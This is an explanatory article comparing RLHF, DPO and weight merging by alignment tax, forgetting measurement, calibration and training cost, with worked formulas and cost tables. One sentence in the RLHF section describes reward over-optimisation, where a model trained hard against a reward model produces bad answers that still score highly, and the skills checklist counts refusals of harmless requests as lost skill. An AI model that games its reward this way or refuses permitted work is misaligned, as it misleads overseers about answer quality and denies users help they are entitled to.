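# DPO, RLHF and weight merging compared: cost, what they change in a model, and how much general skill survives

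## What the three methods do, and why alignment can cost a model some of its skills

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In the first stage, pre-training, the network practices this on a vast collection of web pages, books and code, and in the process learns facts, languages, arithmetic and some programming. A pre-trained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training, which covers all later training, shapes how the model answers. Alignment is the part of post-training that aims to make the answers match what people want.

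Alignment training can weaken skills a model already had. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) align a model by training it on people's judgements of which answer is better. Weight merging combines the parameters (the learned numbers inside the network) of two or more trained models without further training, so a developer needs an aligned model before merging. People who compare DPO with merging are usually comparing DPO alone with DPO followed by merging.

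### From pre-training to the alignment step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and many later projects follow the same sequence. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote the examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected) to the same prompt. The alignment step then trained the SFT model further, using the preferences these comparisons revealed.

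The starting model is the model before the alignment step under study, and the aligned model is the model after it. For InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step, the starting model was the SFT model, not GPT-3 itself. During training, a frozen copy of the starting model usually serves as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the new model has diverged from it.

### The three methods

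RLHF uses the preference pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers. The model being trained then writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another network to predict the reward, which shows whether an answer did better than expected. GRPO, a newer algorithm, drops that network and instead compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. Both are on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model. Developers need this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and if the model is trained hard enough against it, the model starts producing bad answers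 that still get high scores.

DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model or fresh answers. For each answer in a pair, it compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under the reference model. Training raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one on this measure, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The method is called offline because the answers never change during training. If people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preference, the best possible model under DPO's loss is also the best possible model under RLHF's reward and penalty. Real runs of the two methods may still produce different models, because data and training are limited. The original DPO experiments used models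 of at most 6 billion parameters.

Weight merging, in its simplest form, averages the corresponding parameters of two models. If a parameter is 0.20 in the starting model and 0.30 in the aligned model, an even average gives 0.25. The merge coefficient a is the aligned model's share of the mixture, so a = 0 gives the starting model, a = 1 gives the aligned model, and a = 0.2 sets this parameter to 0.22. Merging repeats this calculation for billions of parameters and needs no training data, but the two models must be compatible. Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that two networks trained from different random starting parameters can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so a plain average of the two makes no sense. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor are far more compatible, and an aligned model is fine-tuned directly from its starting model. Crisostomi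 describes averaging a base model with its fine-tuned version as a common way to recover lost general skills, though it has been studied less systematically than other kinds of merging. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested it on alignment in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* and found that it beat nearly every other remedy they tried.

### Skills kept and skills lost

General skills are the abilities that the alignment step was not meant to change, such as knowledge, mathematics, coding, translation and instruction following. Retention is how much of the starting model's general skill the aligned model keeps, and forgetting is how much it loses. Training can also disturb a separate property, calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

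The loss of skill caused by alignment training is called the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the phrase first appears in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term originally covered more than lost skill. The definition on the *alignment tax* page of LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place, also includes extra developer time and computing. Research on language models has mostly narrowed the term to lost performance, which is the sense used here.

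In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic looked for such a tax before RLHF was in wide use. They tested two mild interventions, neither of which was RLHF: placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each request, and training models to behave as if those conversations were there. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations made small models clearly worse, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with them. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

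The best-known evidence that alignment can weaken some of a model's skills comes from the InstructGPT paper. The table shows the scores Ouyang and colleagues reported for their largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples. A higher score is better in every case.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
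| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Judging whether a passage supports a claim (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

Retention on SQuADv2 is 74 per cent measured from GPT-3 and 79 per cent measured from the SFT model, the RLHF step's actual starting point. The baseline matters even more on HellaSwag, where SFT caused the whole loss and RLHF recovered some of it. On DROP, RLHF caused all of the loss. The team removed much of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the RLHF updates.

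A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, reported a more encouraging result, based on average accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models showed "severe 'alignment taxes'" after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it contained some. Bai and colleagues called these gains alignment bonuses and warned that research on small models alone could be misleading.

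Model size does not explain the disagreement between the two groups. After RLHF, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 by about 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion. The groups' tests and training differed. Bai and colleagues' seven tests included no translation and neither of the two reading tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell, and their models went through no SFT on contractors' demonstrations. The models date from 2022 or before, so the figures are not reliable estimates of how much skill a current model would lose to alignment.

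The usual explanation for why preference training harms translation is that the same parameters serve every skill, while the preference data cover only some of them. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training data, for example, was in English. An update that makes a helpful English answer more likely can also change parameters that French translation depended on, and the reward does not measure that damage. Experiments by Lin and colleagues broadly fit this explanation. As the reward rose during the alignment of a 3-billion-parameter model, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, but common-sense question answering improved at first and declined only later.

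Some of a measured loss may only reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers. SQuADv2 scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points while still finding the right fact. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases by measuring what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. It counts harmful drift in any of the three as forgetting, a wider definition than lost knowledge, so it can include declines that a knowledge test would miss. In one case, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on legal data gained 0.4 per cent on a standard knowledge test and 0.7 per cent on an instruction-following test, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4 per cent.

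### Measuring distance and trade-offs

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one model's probabilities over answers have moved from another's. For an aligned model P and a reference model Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer y to a prompt and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first answer contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.529, and the second contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.161. The divergence is 0.368. Had the aligned model moved only to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be 0.020, and had it not moved at all, zero. Order matters: with P and Q swapped, the first example gives 0.511.

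A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so practitioners estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the aligned model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the aligned model's probability and the reference model's. RLHF uses this divergence as a penalty, and DPO's loss has it built in. Bai and colleagues found that for much of RLHF training, reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. A model can be close to its reference on chat requests but far from it on French translation, and an average over chat requests would miss that.

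Because improving alignment can reduce a model's general skill, researchers often judge methods by their Pareto front, the set of results where neither alignment nor retained skill can improve without some loss of the other. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to the starting model's 60 per cent of the time, and A retains 95 per cent of the starting model's general skill. Model B reaches 70 and 90 per cent, and model C reaches 65 and 85. B beats C on both measures, so C is not on the front. The choice between A and B depends on how much the developer values alignment relative to retained skill. One method has a better front than another if it retains more skill at every level of alignment.

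### Rewards from people and rewards from a checker

Much of the recent evidence on reinforcement learning and forgetting comes from training without human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checking program replaces the reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the typical cases, in which a rule-based checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or unit tests run the model's code. The model earns a reward only if its answer passes.

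According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, RLHF has to estimate what people want from noisy and conflicting choices, whereas a checker used as the reward is seldom wrong but may reject almost every answer, so training has to search for rare successes. A checker also works only on tasks with verifiable answers, and even there it captures a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

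Checkable rewards do not protect general skills by themselves. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, on reasoning rewards alone reduced its performance on perception by 7 per cent. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes similar losses under RLHF and under SFT that concentrates on reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the gains from RLHF and from checkable rewards, keeping the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed and varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. RLHF on open-ended prompts improved conversation and also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on checkable rewards improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those of RLHF.

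Evidence from checkable rewards therefore applies only partly to RLHF. Findings about how on-policy training works, such as how far a model moves when it learns from its own answers, have a fair chance of holding for both. Findings that depend on what the reward favours are much less safe to transfer. For example, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. They suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned that preference. A program that checks only the final answer to a sum would not reward hedging in this way.

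## Measuring what a model keeps and loses

To compare how much skill RLHF, DPO and merging preserve, testers have to start every run from the same model. As InstructGPT's scores showed, measured retention depends on which model is the baseline. If one team applies DPO to a pre-trained model and another applies RLHF to a model that has already been through SFT, part of the difference between their results comes from SFT. Testers need to compare a merged model with the starting model to see what skill is still missing, and with the aligned model to see what the merge restored or damaged.

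### Setting up the test

The tests should cover much more than the subjects in the alignment data, and prompts and decoding should stay the same throughout. Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Its main setting, temperature, controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely next piece of text. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, asked for step-by-step reasoning and required the letter of the chosen option on the last line. The one exception to the shared setup was that they had to add worked examples to the prompts for pre-trained models, which often fail to keep to a format without them. Comparisons that start from a pre-trained model are therefore slightly less controlled than comparisons between two chat models.

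Testing and training both involve random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. Thede and colleagues tested each model with three different seeds and averaged the results. This evens out random variation in the answers, but only a second training run can reveal variation caused by training.

The tester should also record how much alignment improved, because a training run that barely changes the model will score very well on retention. If the developer also uses the skill tests to choose training settings, the final comparison should use new questions.

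### Counting answers lost and gained

Average accuracy hides much of what training does, because new right answers cancel out new wrong ones. A model that learns the name of one American president and forgets another has the same average as before. Harmon and colleagues therefore put the same N questions to a model before and after training and count the changes in each direction:

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

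B = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

F is forgetting and B is gain, which the paper calls backward transfer. The change in average accuracy is B − F.

Guessing produces some of these changes. On a question with k options, a model that guesses at random makes k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one. If its overall accuracy is a, then a share 1 − a of its answers are wrong, and the share that are lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after training, and subtract the result from F:

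corrected F = F − [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

They subtract the same amount from B, and replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before alignment and 78 per cent after it, losing 70 right answers and gaining 50. Raw forgetting is 7 per cent and raw gain is 5 per cent. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before alignment is 0.20/3, or 0.067. Multiplying that by 0.22, the share answered wrongly afterwards, gives 0.015. Subtracting this from both raw figures leaves corrected forgetting of about 5.5 per cent and corrected gain of about 3.5 per cent, although the average fell by only 2 points. About 67 of the original 800 right answers were lucky, so the model really knew about 733 and lost roughly 55 of them.

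The paper's illustration does not match its formula. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent, raw forgetting is 10 per cent, and the paper puts corrected forgetting at "about 6%". Raw forgetting equals the drop in accuracy, so the model gained no correct answers, and the formula gives 0.10 − 0.067 × 0.30, which is 8 per cent.

The correction is also rather weak, because it assumes that a question the model guessed before training is no more likely than any other to come out wrong afterwards. Suppose training changes nothing, and the model guesses again on the 267 questions it does not know. About 67 of those guesses were right the first time, and three quarters of these, or 50, will be wrong the second time. The formula would remove only 13. In the worked example, fresh guesses could account for 50 of the 70 lost answers and all 50 of the gained ones. The tester can find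 out how many changes come from chance by running the starting model twice and comparing the two sets of answers.

### The noise floor

*Phantom Gains* (2026) tested the same unaltered model twice on 200 mathematics problems. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so 7.5 per cent of the verdicts changed. The model always took the likeliest next piece of text, which many people expect to give identical answers every time. Much of the variation arose because the server was processing many requests at once. In a separate check, handling the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by an estimated success rate instead of a single answer gave one loss and no gains.

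*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and averaging repeated answers reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of test questions, since another set could have been equally good, and repetition does not remove it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which helps because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang's figures show that two models' separate averages must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A gap of 2 to 4 points is enough when questions are paired and repeated answers are averaged.

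In the worked example, the paired standard error of the 2-point fall is

√(0.07 + 0.05 − 0.02²) / √1,000 = 0.011

or 1.1 points. By the usual standard a difference should exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 2.1 points, so the fall just misses. Treating the two averages as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and the fall would look like nothing at all. Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. It also warns against counting several paraphrases of one question as independent evidence.

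Chance also distorts comparisons between a model's final state and its best earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during training. The best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one, so even a model that never gets worse will appear to have forgotten something. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, deal with this by drawing up to 160 answers to each question at each checkpoint. They use half the answers to pick the best checkpoint and the other half to score it. In one of their GRPO runs on competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average success rate rose from 23.7 to 34.4 per cent. That net rise of 10.7 points consisted of gains of 28.2 points and losses of 17.5.

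*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another GRPO run, where accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps while the number of questions the model had once solved but now got wrong kept climbing. Some of the paper's evidence for forgetting is weaker than it looks. Among 1,275 reviews of questions that the model had once answered correctly in all sixteen tries, 21 per cent contained at least one wrong answer, but a model with a constant success rate of 98.5 per cent on those questions would produce about the same figure without forgetting anything.

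### Forgetting at different stages of training

Harmon and colleagues applied their count to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using twelve public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subject areas. The table gives corrected totals, as percentages of questions, for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
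| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a pre-trained model | R1-Distill-Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |
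| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Models usually gained more correct answers from instruction tuning than they lost, with the largest gains in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss from instruction tuning fell from 8.5 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 6.7 per cent at 32 billion. Reasoning training that started from a pre-trained model caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning and produced larger gains. When it started from a chat model and used a lot of data, the results varied widely. The researchers found no single factor that explained them, though narrow training data seemed to do more harm than a broad mixture.

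Losses also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3 per cent on the questions grouped as culture and gained 19.3 per cent in mathematics. But the culture group has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so its result is weak evidence about culture in general.

The study's results are not enough to rank the methods compared here. Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT with reinforcement learning because the two had similar effects, and they did not measure RLHF or DPO separately. Most of their figures compare released models, so each figure reflects everything the developer did between releases. They also tested merging and found it did not reliably reduce forgetting.

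It is hard to say how much of the measured loss is noise. The totals usually vary by half a point or less, but this doesn't rule out noise, because an unaltered model would also change roughly the same number of answers on every repeat. The closest thing to a test of the noise floor is Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning seems to have barely altered, which lost 1.3 per cent and gained 1.4. Smaller models guess more, so their noise floor is probably higher, but chance is unlikely to explain losses of 18 or 29 per cent.

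### A checklist of skills

Multiple-choice tests miss much of what people use a model for. CapTrack, the test suite by Thede and colleagues, draws on 28 existing benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. Its three groups of skills make a useful checklist.

| Group | Skills to test | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do, given an ideal prompt | Knowledge, mathematics and code; reasoning; understanding a supplied text; faithfulness to sources; robustness to rewording, new domains and other languages | Accuracy on knowledge questions and on reworded versions of them; rate of invented facts |
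| What it does by default | Willingness to answer harmless, unsafe and incomplete requests; amount of relevant information; length, hedging and formatting | Refusal rate; share of the relevant points covered; answer length |
| How it carries out instructions | Following constraints; output format; use of software tools; consistency over several turns; long documents; citations | Share of constraints met; share of outputs a program can read; correct choice of tool |

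Alignment is supposed to change some of these. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests should count more refusals of those requests as alignment gained and more refusals of harmless ones as skill lost. Shorter answers may be a fault or an improvement, depending on the product. It is best to decide which changes count as losses before seeing the results.

Thede and colleagues express every score as a percentage change from the starting model. They call a loss of 1 to 5 per cent minor, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 major and anything beyond 20 catastrophic. A fall from 80 to 78 points is a loss of 2.5 per cent, while a fall from 10 to 9 is a loss of 10 per cent, even though it is half as many points. The original scores should therefore appear next to the percentages. Of the suite's 52 measures, 14 use another language model as judge. Across ten judges, the measured changes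 had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a loss of about a point on one of those measures is weak evidence of a real decline.

### Calibration

Calibration needs a measure of its own, because a model can become overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. The usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). On a multiple-choice test, confidence is typically the probability that the model gives to the option it picks. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

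ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a starting model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.80 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.40 and it gets 18 right, an accuracy of 0.45. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps weighted by bin size, is also 0.05. After alignment the model gives the same 63 right answers, but with a confidence of 0.95 every time. All the answers now fall into one bin, and the ECE is 0.95 − 0.63, or 0.32. Real models can change this much. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored half a point below the pre-trained version on a knowledge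 test, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 63% of questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.63 on every question has an ECE of zero.

### Lost, or only harder to elicit

A wrong answer may mean that the model has lost a skill, or that the test no longer brings the skill out. The easiest way to check is to read the answers. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained heavily on code sometimes gave a number where the test wanted a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program, where the scoring software could miss it. This probably explains some of the 17.7 per cent loss for Nemotron Code Reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, traced an apparent loss of common sense to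 the answer format. In another case, a loss of 3.2 points on Greek tests remained after the researchers repaired the format. The only loss they accepted as clearly genuine was in the models' ability to follow the required answer format.

The tester can next try adding worked examples to the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained models, forgetting looked much smaller with worked examples than with an ordinary chat prompt, where it looked large. The starting model should get the examples too, since they may raise both models' scores. Suppose the starting model scores 80 without examples and 84 with them, while the aligned model scores 70 and 83. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, so most of the loss was in how readily the aligned model used the skill.

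Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave an early explanation in work first released in 2023. They argue that a model has to infer from the prompt what task it faces, and that fine-tuning skews this inference. Harmon and colleagues summarise this as the model still having the right capability but applying the wrong one. A prompt that presents the task differently can then bring the lost skill back. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes, from experiments with synthetic data, that a drop in performance often means the model has stopped connecting its knowledge to the task. Brief training on a few old examples can repair this, and it is also a useful test, because if a few examples restore performance on many other questions, the model had not lost the knowledge.

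In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on biographies of new people whose details resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new people continued. The model never saw the first set again, so the facts must have survived the collapse. Later, recall of the first set declined again, slowly and permanently. A test during the collapse would have greatly overstated the permanent damage.

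Sampling many answers to each question can reveal both skills and losses that a single answer misses. When Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with GRPO, its success rate on a single try rose from 12.3 to 19.7 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 60.2 to 42.7 per cent. The model had become more reliable on some problems but had almost stopped solving others.

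Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the skill directly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own text, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret those rules in a text and use them to predict what came next. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, roughly doubled the time before the behaviour disappeared and quadrupled the time before the underlying knowledge did. A model that learned two languages and then trained on only one showed a similar delay. Both experiments used SFT, so the timing may be different under RLHF or DPO.

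## What each method costs in memory, computing, data and labour

Before training starts, a developer can estimate much of the memory, computing, data and labour a method will need. The estimates below are for a model with 8 billion parameters and assume that every network involved is the same size.

### Memory and arithmetic

Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Four bytes hold the parameter itself, four hold its gradient (how the training loss would change if the parameter did), and eight hold two running averages that Adam, the usual update algorithm, keeps for each parameter. A frozen model has no gradients or averages, and two bytes per parameter are normally enough. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

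*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks each method must keep in memory. PPO trains the model and a critic, a second network that predicts reward. It also uses a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model, for a total of 288 GB. GRPO has no critic and needs 160 GB. DPO needs only the model in training and the reference model, which take 144 GB. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, the developer can compute the reference probabilities once, save them and unload the reference model, which reduces the total to 128 GB.

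GRPO can also use as little as 128 GB if a checking program replaces the reward model and the developer drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training without that penalty. Reinforcement learning also needs a copy of the model to write the answers, and this copy often runs on separate GPUs, the processors that do most AI training.

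The amount of arithmetic follows a similar pattern. A network with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token (a word or part of a word), because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients takes roughly another 4N, so training on a token takes about 6N. DPO also runs a reference model, which adds 2N for a total of 8N. GRPO takes 2N to generate the token, 2N each to run the reward and reference models, and 6N for training, or 12N in all. PPO also has a critic, which takes 2N to make predictions and 6N to train, bringing the total to 20N. These counts ignore the prompt and the extra computation for long texts, and assume that each answer is used for one training pass. PPO often makes several passes, and each additional one adds 12N.

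Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce both counts. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices alongside them. For a model of this size, the matrices might contain 80 million parameters, which take only 1.3 GB of memory to train. Switching the matrices off restores the starting model, so the developer doesn't need a separate reference copy. Training also takes less computation per token, since the frozen parameters need no gradients of their own. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts the backward pass, which computes the gradients, as about 2N instead of 4N, roughly the same as one forward pass.

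| Method | Memory, full training | Memory, LoRA | Operations per token, full training | Operations per token, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 288 GB | 51 GB | 20N | 16N |
| GRPO with a reward model | 160 GB | 33 GB | 12N | 10N |
| DPO | 144 GB | 17 GB | 8N | 6N |

The memory figures leave out activations (the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients) and the cache of earlier text that a model keeps while writing. With long texts, these can take more memory than everything else combined. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, regardless of text length, GRPO on a model of roughly 4.7 billion parameters needs a fixed 69 GiB of memory in full training and 19 GiB with LoRA (a GiB is 7 per cent larger than a GB). For a text of 128,000 tokens, the totals are 453 and 403 GiB, so LoRA saves only about a tenth.

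A merge reads two 16 GB files and writes a third. It needs no gradients, and Hu and colleagues point out that it can run without GPUs. A plain average takes about three operations per parameter, or 24 billion for the whole model, while DPO uses 64 billion for a single token.

The number of tokens often affects total computation more than the computation needed per token. Suppose a developer has 60,000 prompts, with answers averaging 500 tokens. DPO processes two answers per prompt, or 60 million tokens, while GRPO with eight answers per prompt generates 240 million. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, DPO would take 2.7 hours and GRPO 16. GRPO would take about six times as long because it uses four times as many answers and needs 1.5 times as much computation per token.

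### Why writing answers takes so long

Reinforcement learning takes longer than its operation count suggests. In DPO the answers already exist, so the model can process all the tokens of an answer at once. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its answers one token at a time, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes in a row. Every pass reads all the parameters from memory. Nvidia's H100 GPU reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass over 16 GB of parameters takes nearly 5 milliseconds and the whole answer takes at least 48 seconds, even if the arithmetic took no time. The GPU can write many answers in parallel and share each read among them, but this doesn't make any single answer faster.

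In a test by Ettinger and colleagues on eight GPUs, their improved software generated 2,949 tokens per second, more than three times the speed of the older version, but still used only about 1 per cent of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity. In one of their main runs, a training step lasted about 1,000 seconds, of which training itself took 125. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they assigned 160 GPUs to generating text and 64 to training, and the training GPUs were still idle most of the time.

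Uneven answer lengths make the waiting worse. The Olmo 3 reasoning answers averaged 14,628 tokens but could reach about 32,000, and a system that waits for a whole batch to finish would waste up to 54 per cent of its computing. The team's software instead began a new answer whenever one finished, and updated the model's parameters while other answers were still in progress. These and other changes cut a run from about 15 days to 6, but they required a good deal of engineering that DPO would not have needed.

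Writing answers does not take up most of the time in every run. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model. In the first, writing answers took 23 per cent of the time and training took 41 per cent. In the second, where answers averaged about 3,700 tokens and a few reached the limit of 16,384, writing them took 87 per cent.

### What open projects have spent

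*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts available, listing the GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) used for every stage of Olmo 3. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out long reasoning first. The table covers only the final runs, on H100 GPUs.

| Stage | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Think |
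|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 225 | 775 | 286 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 472 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 27,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 3,305 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 68,500 |
| Reinforcement learning as a multiple of DPO | 17 | 7 | 34 | 145 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, DPO cost about $1,300 for the 32B Think model and reinforcement learning about $190,000. The figures for that model are approximate. Ettinger and colleagues describe a 21-day extension of its reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs. If every GPU ran throughout, the extension would have used about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 in the table.

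Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a form of GRPO with mostly checkable rewards, and a language model judged chat answers. The Instruct models are the better guide for someone planning RLHF on ordinary conversation because their answers are shorter.

Smaller projects also report that reinforcement learning takes more computing than preference optimisation. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which used LoRA, estimates 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100 and about 80 hours for GRPO on two to four H100s, or five to ten times as many GPU-hours. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the long stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, while further pre-training, SFT and preference optimisation together took 327.

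At the largest scale, reinforcement learning can take more computing than pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a campaign that occupied about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for roughly four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generating answers for every GPU used for training. If fully used, those GPUs would have provided about 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for the model's pre-training.

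A short reinforcement learning run can still take little compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and about 17,205 for SFT. The released model went through only 40 steps of reinforcement learning, and the list omits tests, retries and discarded runs.

### Tuning and failed runs

Most of the computing in post-training goes into runs that nobody releases. Morrison and colleagues counted 1,947 GPU-hours for the four final DPO runs and 65,322 for the experiments behind them. For reinforcement learning, the final runs took about 115,000 GPU-hours and the experiments about 1.3 million. Reinforcement learning therefore used 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO in the final runs, and 21 times as many when the experiments are included. An estimate of DPO's computing needs based only on the final runs would be too low by a factor of about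 35.

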